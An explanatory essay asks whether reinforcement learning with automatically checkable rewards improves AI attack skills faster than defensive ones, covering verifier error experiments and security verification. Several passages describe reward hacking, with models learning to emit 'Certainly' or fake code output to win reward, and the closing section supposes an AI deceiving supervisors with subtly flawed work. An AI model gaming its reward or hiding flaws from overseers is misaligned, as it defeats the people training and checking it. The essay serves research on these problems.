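# Does training AI on checkable rewards favour harmful skills over protective ones?

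## What verifiable rewards are, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the system so that it does more of what scored well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train a model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and later use RL to improve it. Since about 2025, much of that later training has used tasks where a computer can automatically check whether the model succeeded. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "the de facto new major stage" in building a model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

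Attacks on computer systems often suit this kind of training, because a break-in either works or fails. It is harder to tell whether a defence works, since a future attack may get past it. Several writers on computer security conclude that the training behind much of AI's recent progress will improve models' attack skills faster than their defensive skills. The same reasoning might extend to biology and AI safety research.

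### How a model learns from reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the training loop in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step, its model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, and a program scored every answer. The training algorithm compared each score with the average for the same question and adjusted the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was given no worked solutions during this training, only the scores.

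Human preference is an older source of scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the example of a user who asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The human rater prefers the second. Developers use many such choices to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would favour, and its prediction becomes the reward. Liu and colleagues describe this feedback as noisy and subjective, and they warn that the model being trained may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. NIST, the US standards agency, lists this problem under its usual name, reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without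 doing the intended task.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, called a verifier, partly to prevent such hacking. For a maths problem with one numerical answer, DeepSeek required the model to put its final answer in a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known correct answer. For a programming problem, the verifier compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases prepared in advance. Neither check relies on anyone's opinion, but both can err. A lucky guess gets full marks in the maths task, and a faulty program can pass if the tests don't cover its faults.

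DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large training runs. It did use them for general conversation, where rules could not score the responses, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

### The verifier's law

In 2025 Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this experience into a general rule. Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He named five conditions that make a task verifiable:

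- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, and does more than pass or fail them.

The boxed maths answer meets the first four conditions. It gives only a pass or a fail, though Wei points out that averaging over many problems produces a graded score. Missing even one condition can hinder training. In ordinary software engineering, tests are fairly objective but slow, and DeepSeek reported that long evaluation times had kept it from applying RL to such work on a large scale. As a result, R1 improved little on its predecessor in software engineering.

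People can also make a task easier to verify by doing the hard work beforehand. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. Other tasks are hard to make verifiable in this way. Wei's example is a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

The "law" is a conjecture from experience. Wei offers no unit for verifiability or ease of training, so "proportional" is not meant literally. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them. But he also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks struggle to become popular, so his sample contains few of the tasks that could prove him wrong. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI far stronger on checkable tasks than on others. The question here is whether that unevenness favours harmful skills over protective ones.

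### Harmful, protective and dual-use skills

Harmful capability is skill at causing damage, and protective capability is skill at preventing damage, finding its causes or repairing it. Many skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both purposes. The standard example is finding bugs. Suppose a file server has a flaw that lets outsiders read private files. An attacker and a maintainer do the same work to find it, but the attacker can then steal the files, while the maintainer can fix the flaw.

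Once a flaw is found, attackers and defenders need different skills. Turning the flaw into a reliable break-in is mostly an attacker's job, and writing a repair that leaves the server usable is a defender's. The skills still overlap, because defenders use working exploits to show that a flaw is real. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this case in its title. According to the industry analyst Fernando Montenegro, in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026), OpenAI has divided its security programme, Daybreak, into a "Blue" tier for reviewing code and checking repairs and a "Red" tier for authorised flaw-hunting and exploit testing. Reviewing code and hunting for flaws require much the same ability. The more of a model's new skill both sides can use, the less the training can favour one side.

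### The argument in five links

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. How fast a model learns a task through RL depends on the quality of the task's verifier.
2. Harmful tasks have cheaper and more reliable verifiers than the matching protective tasks. This is the verifiability asymmetry.
3. Developers train their models where good verifiers exist.
4. The resulting gains do not carry over enough to protective tasks.
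5. Harmful capability therefore pulls away from protective capability.

Those who have argued for the attack-and-defence version differ in how much of this reasoning they accept. Hamidreza Saghir's April 2026 essay, *The verification asymmetry*, comes closest to accepting all of it. He writes that an attacker has to show only that one flaw exists, while a defender has to show that none remains, and that RL needs the sort of clean reward that only the attacker's task supplies. But he leaves the last step open, because defenders can use attacking agents on their own systems. Epp, in *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, applies Wei's law to security and says that offence is winning, but most of his advice concerns verifiers that defenders could build. Montenegro calls the gap structural but predicts that better models will widen it "about as often as they narrow it", which, read literally, means he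 expects no trend.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) write in *CWE-bench*, a test of how well AI agents repair software, that "offensive success is self-certifying" and that defensive success is not. They use this difference to explain why tests of attack skill have multiplied, but do not claim that training has created a gap between attack and defence skills. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in how the field judges human researchers. An attack paper need only break one model under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold everywhere.

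Most of these advocates have a commercial interest. Sysdig (2024), a cloud-security company, announced Epp as its chief information security officer. Montenegro's employer, the Futurum Group, sells advice to technology companies, and he advises security vendors in his report to sell proof. The CWE-bench team works at Collinear AI. According to Collinear's job advertisement *Research Scientist/ Research Engineer*, leading AI labs use its product to find weaknesses in their agents and to generate training data. Such a company gains if labs decide they need better checks for protective work. Saghir published on a personal site that lists no employer. These interests don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to look for evidence that the advocates did not produce.

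### What evidence would break each link

The claim that learning depends on the verifier would be wrong if models learned just as quickly from slow, noisy or subjective rewards. R1's final training stage, which added preference rewards, offers weak evidence that they might. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers users would prefer, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its maths scores, which had already been through heavy training, hardly moved. The evidence is weak because a preference test may simply reward a model for pleasing the kind of judge it trained on. Researchers are also trying to extend automatic rewards to subjects with less clear-cut answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a graded reward that the model itself computes from how well its answer agrees with a reference answer, with no hand-written rules. If such methods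 work well, a precise verifier will matter less, though this method still needs somebody to supply the reference answer.

The verifiability asymmetry would not hold if protective tasks had checks as easy and reliable as those for harmful tasks, or if many harmful tasks lacked such checks. Epp lists some protective tasks that may have them. A defender can plant fake credentials that no honest user has reason to touch, so any use of them signals an intruder. A program can instantly confirm that a company's storage is closed to the public. How much defensive work can be checked this easily is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between repairing software, spotting intruders and checking an AI system's behaviour.

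Developers' choices are the least technical part of the argument. Labs now pay heavily for training environments, each of which combines a task, a setting for the model to work in and a verifier. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Lupo of Deeptune, a start-up that sells environments, told Fortune (2026) that AI can learn anything that fits into one, "from editing a video to building an LBO in Excel" (a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company with borrowed money), though a seller has an interest in saying so. The spending suggests that labs commission new verifiers as well as using existing ones, and they could commission verifiers for protective skills. Evidence that they already do so on a comparable scale, or that they keep attack tasks out of training, would refute this part of the argument.

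Results from R1's intermediate versions give some support to the argument that skills don't transfer. A round of RL on reasoning tasks raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while the score on ArenaHard, another test of user preference, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Gains on checkable tasks can therefore fail to transfer to other tasks. But finding a flaw and fixing it have much more in common than maths and agreeable conversation do. The decisive experiment would be to train a model on attack tasks alone and then measure its protective skills. If those improved about as much as its attack skills, the argument would no longer be convincing in that field, however much the verifiers favoured attack tasks.

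Testing for the predicted gap requires repeated measurements on comparable tasks. A steady or shrinking gap would count against the conclusion, but a growing one would not be enough to establish it, because attack skill could improve faster for reasons unrelated to verifiers, such as the amount of data or money on each side.

### Level, growth and harm

Discussions often confuse how good models are at a skill now, how fast they are improving at it, and how much damage results in the world. CWE-bench measures the first. The best agent repaired 67% of the tasks on its first attempt, but that figure alone doesn't show whether models are improving faster at repair or at attack.

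Epp cites figures from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In one year, the share of flaws that the systems found rose from 37% to 77%, and the share that they patched rose from 25% to 61%. Whether the gap grew depends on the scale used. It widened from 12 to 16 percentage points, but patching grew faster in relative terms, multiplying by about 2.4 against 2.1 for finding. Epp presents the numbers as a sign that offence is winning, but finding flaws is a dual-use skill, and the share patched, which measures the purely protective skill, more than doubled.

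Harm depends on more than skill. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in widely used software. Montenegro reports that within a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but that maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 reported issues by then. Defenders were the first to get a much greater ability to find flaws, and the public's safety then depended on how quickly people could write, test and install repairs. Damage can also increase without a gap in skill. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that AI agents don't have to outperform human experts to be useful to criminals, since speed or scale may be enough, and adds that nobody yet knows how much attackers and defenders will each gain from AI.

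## How a verifier's quality affects the speed of learning

The argument begins with the claim that a model learns a task faster when it has a better verifier. Part of this follows from the arithmetic of the training algorithm. To test the rest, researchers have trained models on deliberately corrupted verdicts and measured how much the models still learned.

### One training step

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that compared each of its answers with the average for the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the formula. Each attempt in a group gets a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread) to get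 the attempt's "advantage". Training then makes similar attempts more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has one of −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every attempt's advantage is zero, so the algorithm can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones and the model learns nothing from the task.

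Only groups that contain both passes and failures are useful for learning. If the model succeeds at a rate p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed in this way is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, nearly every group is mixed when p is 50%. The chance falls to 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and under 2% when p is 0.1%. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which documents a large recent training run, describes a filter that removes the all-pass and all-fail groups, though generating them still uses compute.

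The model learns more from some useful groups than from others. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived equations for an idealised version of GRPO with a perfect verifier. The gain per step is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the model's success rate. The gain peaks at a success rate of 50% and is about 127 times smaller at 1%. So even a perfect verifier helps little on a task the model almost never solves.

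### What a wrong verdict costs

A verifier can pass a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a successful one, which is a false negative. Let a be the share of failed attempts that it passes and b the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Successful attempts then earn a reward with probability 1 − b, and failed ones with probability a. The average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b).

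GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so the constant a cancels, leaving the true success rate multiplied by 1 − a − b. This factor, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, is the difference between the average reward for a success and for a failure. It would be 1 with a perfect verifier. When J is zero, the verdicts contain no information, and when it is negative, training makes the model worse.

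Two security tasks illustrate the effect, using figures that are invented but plausible. In the first, the model must break into a test server and read a secret file. Nobody can produce the secret without getting in, so there are no false positives, but the server crashes in 2% of successful attempts. In the second, the model must decide which alerts point to a real attack and trace how the intruder got in. The verifier compares the model's answer with an analyst's old notes, which are sometimes wrong or incomplete.

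| | Break-in | Alert triage |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (a) | 0% | 15% |
| False-negative rate (b) | 2% | 25% |
| Signal (1 − a − b) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Average reward if 10% of attempts succeed | 0.098 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded attempts that really succeeded | 100% | 36% |
| The same, if only 1% of attempts succeed | 100% | 5% |

If only the signal mattered, the model would learn triage about 1.6 times more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap, because false rewards also increase the standard deviation. Under Rad and colleagues' equations, the model learns triage 2.2 times more slowly at a 10% success rate and 6 times more slowly at 1%. False positives slow learning most on hard tasks, where there are many failures to reward by mistake and few successes.

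Real verifiers vary about as much as these two. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, in which a rule-based checker had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%, giving a signal of 0.90. A language model doing the same job had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, giving a signal of 0.50.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

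Rad and colleagues tested their equations on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| False positives | False negatives | Signal (J) | Accuracy after training | Share of the clean gain |
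|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | None |

The share of the gain that remained roughly followed J, and the model collapsed once J fell below zero. At the same J, false positives reduced the gain more than false negatives did. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% false negatives and to 46.8% with 10% false positives. In theory, a model trained with a noisy verifier eventually catches up as long as J is positive, though at a J of 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether that happens in practice.

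Other experiments found smaller losses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, which raised its score from 49 to 89 points out of 100. When they reversed all the verdicts in 20% of the groups of attempts, the final score was less than 1 point lower, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The title overstates the evidence, since the statistical uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of nearly 3 points. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the score by almost 4 points. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but on average the correct groups outweigh it. Scattered errors also distort the comparison between attempts within each group. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes two runs of a one-billion-parameter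 model in which the gains with 10% of verdicts randomly reversed were 91% and 106% of the gain without reversals.

This tolerance may depend on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500 when trained with wrong verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct verdicts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were wrong. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the literature may overstate how much noise models can tolerate.

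These results are fairly encouraging for protective tasks. A verifier as poor as the one in the triage example would slow training but not prevent it, provided its errors were random.

### Systematic errors can teach the wrong thing

Verifiers tend to fail on particular kinds of answer rather than at random, and a model can learn to produce those kinds. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and added one fault at a time.

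In one run, the verifier passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and kept doing the sums. Soon almost every attempt earned a reward, so rewards no longer differed within each group of attempts, and the model stopped improving at a mediocre level. In another run, the word was "python". The model began to write code-like text with made-up output and lost the ability to do the sums. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for this run, against 85.6% with the sound verifier.

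Systematic false negatives did much less harm than false positives. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. A model can adapt to a false negative and still do the task, but a false positive can let it earn the reward without doing the task. If a triage verifier accepted "needs further investigation" for any alert, for example, the model would probably learn to give that answer every time.

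The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues tested one verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, because it consistently pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low. This limits the formula's use to a developer, since a and b may be small at first and grow as the model learns to exploit the fault.

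Wrong answer keys are another systematic error. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned well even from answer keys that were entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one such data set and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on the rest were 8–10% less accurate than models trained on correct keys, and no more accurate than models rewarded just for putting their answers in a box. They also corrected 600 examples from a popular data set of database queries, 62% of which contained human mistakes. Models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. An analyst's old notes are an answer key of this sort, so the triage example probably understates the harm.

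*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are often wrong. Many tests of a defence are like this, because a defence that passes may still fail against a later attack. As the title suggests, the proposed remedy is to learn only from the rejections.

Developers can also combine a cheap, faulty verifier with a correct one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the correct verifier at every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the stalls, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step. Occasional expert checks could therefore be enough when a verifier is mildly faulty, but a badly faulty one would need them much more often.

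### Delay, cost and the supply of tasks

An accurate verifier may still be too slow or too expensive for RL. Each step of Xiaomi's run used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, which made 25,088 attempts to check. The table shows how long checking one such step would take, and how much it would cost, with three kinds of check. The times and prices are round, roughly realistic assumptions.

| Check | Time and price | Checks per day | Time for one step | Cost of one step |
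|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test, one machine | 1 second; $0.10 per machine-hour | 86,400 | 7 hours | $0.70 |
| Review by one expert | 30 minutes; $50 each | 16 | 1,568 working days | $1.25 million |
| Laboratory assay, 96 samples at a time | 3 days; $10 per sample | 32 | 784 days | $250,000 |

Hiring more experts or running more assays at once raises the number of checks per day but does not shorten the wait for each result. With 262 sets of samples running in parallel, a laboratory could check the whole step in three days. A hundred steps would still take 300 days, because the model has to learn from one batch before it makes the next. A developer could continue training while waiting, but the results would be for attempts by an outdated version of the model.

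Cost is a separate obstacle to expert review. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, 12.7% of it on grading. At the assumed price, expert review of a single training step would use almost half the budget. The same expert hours can support much more training if they are spent writing reusable tests.

Developers can also run out of useful tasks, because a model learns nothing more from a task once it solves it every time. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) advise developers to pick tasks that the model fails on the first attempt but solves on a later one, and to choose again as it improves. Developers may need only a modest number of tasks, since Plesner and colleagues got a large gain from 374 problems. But each task needs a trustworthy answer or test. For their 600 database questions, Zhu and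 Kang had one author propose each correction and another confirm it.

### Does the training add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it reliable at what it could already do sometimes. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds only reliability, the "base" model (the model before RLVR) should catch up as k grows.

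In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the base model's working on the school maths problems it had solved least often. For 24 of the 25 problems they checked, at least one solution used sound reasoning.

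Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing thousands of attempts at many of the questions. One model was ProRL, which its developers had trained for unusually long to expand its abilities. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the base model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

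Results from random rewards also support this view. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen maths model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with rewards unrelated to its answers, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. It is very unlikely to have learned new mathematics from such rewards. It may have memorised part of the test, since it could complete more than half of the questions from their opening words. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

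The best evidence for new abilities comes from experiments that control all of the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems of various lengths. On problems of familiar lengths, RL improved first attempts but left pass@128 unchanged. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) also reports that models working with images learned spatial tasks that their base versions failed no matter how many attempts they had.

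*Composition-RL* (2026) is weaker support, although its gains are large. After training on pairs of linked problems, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58% to 78% on chains of three. But these are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

Much of the conflict seems to come from the models' starting points. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two simple operations on strings of digits, then used RL to train them to combine the two. Before RL, all three could perform each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems in the test set. RL did not improve two of them. The third rose from 0% to 48% because, according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began. When Qu showed one of the failed models 100 worked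 examples of the combined task before RL, its initial success rate rose to 6%, and RL then raised it to 45%.

The GRPO arithmetic predicts this. RL needs an occasional success to reward, and it can turn a very rare one into a dependable skill. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds that a correct reward with frequent feedback can teach behaviours the base model almost never shows. *Select and Improve* (2026), like Qu's experiment, found that RL extended a combined skill only after the model had seen some examples of it. The question is still open, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls it "contested". Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

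The verifier's law therefore needs qualifying, because a good verifier speeds up learning only where the model already succeeds sometimes. Developers who want to train a protective skill may first have to supply worked examples.

Reliability also matters less to users who can easily check a model's output. An attacker with a clear test of success can run an unreliable model a thousand times and keep the one exploit that works. A defender who cannot tell a correct analysis from the wrong ones gains little from extra attempts, and needs a model that is usually right the first time. A defender without a good verifier therefore has a greater need for a reliable model and more difficulty training one.

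## Why a successful attack is easier to check than safety

The claim that harmful tasks have better verifiers starts from a logical difference. One working break-in proves that a system is vulnerable, but proving it secure means ruling out every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. This difference doesn't fully determine which verifiers developers can build, because some harmful tasks also involve a claim about every case and many protective tasks don't. If it did, no amount of money would let defenders catch up.

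### One example against every case

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can try only a tiny sample, which may miss a whole class of numbers that the circuit gets wrong. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...".

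He meant this for a device that the tester examines only from the outside. His remedy was to study the internal structure and prove it correct. Formal proof is still the only check that covers every case when a program has too many possible inputs to test. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can be enough for a program with few possible inputs, because the tester can try them all.

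Herley (2016) makes a similar argument about computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A failure shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because it may still fail later. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not prove the password safe. He argues that security advice only accumulates, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. Likewise, a verifier for defensive work could mark a model down for leaving out a measure that would have stopped an attack, but it would have no equally clear evidence that a measure was useless.

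Ross Anderson of Cambridge University quantified the attacker's advantage in *Why Information Security is Hard*. In his example, an attacker finds one bug in a year, while a well-funded defender finds 100,000. The defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, which implies that the product has about a million bugs. After ten years the defender will have found that bug, but by then the attacker will have found nine more. The calculation assumes that different people find different bugs. If both sides search with the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same ones, and the defender's chances will be better than in Anderson's example.

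### The missed attack that looks like a correct answer

A defender's mistakes are also harder to see than an attacker's. Saghir describes an AI agent that examines an alert and reports "all clear". The report looks the same whether there was no attack or the agent missed one. The victim may discover a missed attack only months later, when stolen data turns up for sale.

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. For espionage, the median was 122 days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. The victims were the first to find evidence in 52% of Mandiant's investigations. In 34% an outside party told them, and in 14% the attackers did. These figures leave out every intrusion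 that nobody has found. A developer who waited two weeks before scoring an AI's "all clear" would still mark many missed attacks as correct answers.

Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary activity, so even a good detector's alerts are unreliable. Epp gives the example of a company that records a million events a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its detector raises an alert for 99% of malicious events and for 1% of harmless ones.

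| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The detector raises about 10 real alerts and 10,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is 0.1%. It still scores 0.98 on 1 − a − b, the measure used earlier for verifiers, which is as high as the break-in test. Catching every malicious event would hardly change the precision. To make half of the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 1 in 100,000.

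In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached the same requirement for a small network with two intrusions a day. He doubted that detectors could keep false alarms that low and still catch more than half of the intrusions. He also expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms if most were false. Later measurements on real logs and alerts help show how much detectors have improved since then.

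The rarity of attacks also causes problems in training. An agent that answered "all clear" to every event in Epp's example would be right 99.999% of the time, so a developer who rewarded accuracy alone could end up with a detector that never flags an attack. If the developer used the old detector's alerts as examples of attacks, 99.9% of them would be false alarms.

But a developer can choose how common attacks are in a training environment. If half of the events came from staged attacks, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The developer would also know which events were malicious, and so could immediately see which ones the detector missed. However, the model would practise only on attacks that somebody had thought to stage.

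### Hard checks for attackers and easy ones for defenders

The attacker's check is conclusive only when the attack works. A failed exploit may mean that the target has no flaw, that the flaw is somewhere else, or that the attacker made a small mistake. Alperen Keles, who writes about the limits of language models, argues that models improve only where the check measures progress, and uses prime factoring as an example. Anyone can check the proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them together, but a wrong answer gives no indication of how close it was. A hard exploit can be similar, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt both fail in the same way.

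Some attackers also have to stay hidden from every detector and every analyst, which is hard to check. An attacker can test a tool against commercial security products, but not against alarms that a victim keeps private. A lack of reaction proves little, because the defenders may be watching quietly while they prepare a response. A spy who wants to remain in a network for months has much the same problem as the analyst who reports "all clear". A criminal who encrypts a company's files for ransom doesn't have this problem, because the attack only has to stay hidden until the damage is done.

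Several protective tasks can be checked with just one example. A maintainer who finds a bug can prove it with an input that triggers it, known as a proof of concept, just as an attacker would. A defender who has to block a known attack can run it again to see whether it still works. Saghir's own examples from medicine also include a checkable protective task, which is showing that a drug treats a condition. The task he lists as impossible is verifying that a diagnostic system catches every disease.

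In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the idea that a defender's job is to remove every flaw. Defenders can make attacks harder or less damaging without removing any flaws. They can isolate parts of a program so that an attacker needs several flaws instead of one, store passwords in a scrambled form that is less useful to a thief, or shorten the time an intruder has before someone responds. Developers can test many such measures directly, for example by giving an attacking agent one flaw and counting how many files it can reach. This measures the defence only against that agent, but it doesn't require proving the whole system secure.

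The table compares eleven tasks. The delays are rough estimates, and "harmful" and "protective" describe the usual purpose of each task.

| Task | What success means | Available verifier | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | | | | |
| Break into a test server | One way in exists | Read a planted secret file | Seconds to minutes | The exploit fails on other servers |
| Stay hidden in a network | No detector or analyst notices | Run the known detectors | Minutes in a test, months in a real network | An unknown detector notices |
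| Make a chatbot give a forbidden answer | One prompt works | A grading model reads the answer | Seconds | The answer is useless but passes |
| Change political opinions | The average opinion moves | A survey with a control group | Minutes to months | The change soon fades |
| **Protective** | | | | |
| Find a software flaw | One flaw exists | Run the proof of concept | Seconds | The flaw is real but harmless |
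| Block a known attack | This attack fails | Run the attack again | Seconds to minutes | A small variation gets through |
| Repair a flaw | No input triggers it and the program still works | The proof of concept and a set of tests | Minutes to hours | The cause remains |
| Catch an intruder with a fake password | An intruder used it | Any attempt to log in with it | Immediate | The intruder never touches it |
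| Report "all clear" | None of these events was an attack | A later investigation | Days to months | A missed attack counts as correct |
| Keep a chatbot's statements accurate | Each statement is true | Fact-checking | Seconds to hours | The fact-checker is wrong |
| Show that a server is secure | No way in exists | Attack tests, or proof of specific properties | No fixed end | Nobody tried the attack that works |

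Both harmful and protective tasks in the table have fast checks. The tasks without them usually involve a claim about every case, and more of those tasks are protective. Counting rows can't settle whether training favours harmful skills, because someone else could choose or divide the tasks differently. How much the asymmetry matters depends on which skills determine the damage. A defender who can find flaws but can't tell whether a repair is complete has an easy check for only half of the job.

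### Does an adversary make checking harder?

AI safety researchers have had a closely related argument on web forums about whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. This depends on how well the supervisors can check the results. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a wide disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to the single question of how easy checking is. According to the post, Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easy, which would make delegation workable.

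Sceptics reply that this belief comes from a biased choice of examples. Wei's example, sudoku, takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, but it belongs to a class of problems that mathematicians define by how easy the answers are to check. In other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Supporters of Christiano's view answer that a supervisor doesn't need a general method. If it is unclear whether a program will stop, the supervisor can reject it and ask for a simpler one.

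That answer is weaker if the AI system is trying to deceive the supervisor. Such a system would look for work that seems simple and sound but has a hidden flaw, and the supervisor would see no reason to reject it. The optimists propose having another AI system search for flaws. The speaker in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* expects people to miss many subtle bugs in a large codebase, but to find it much easier to judge whether a bug reported by a model is real. In computer security, anyone who doubts the report can test it by running the attack.

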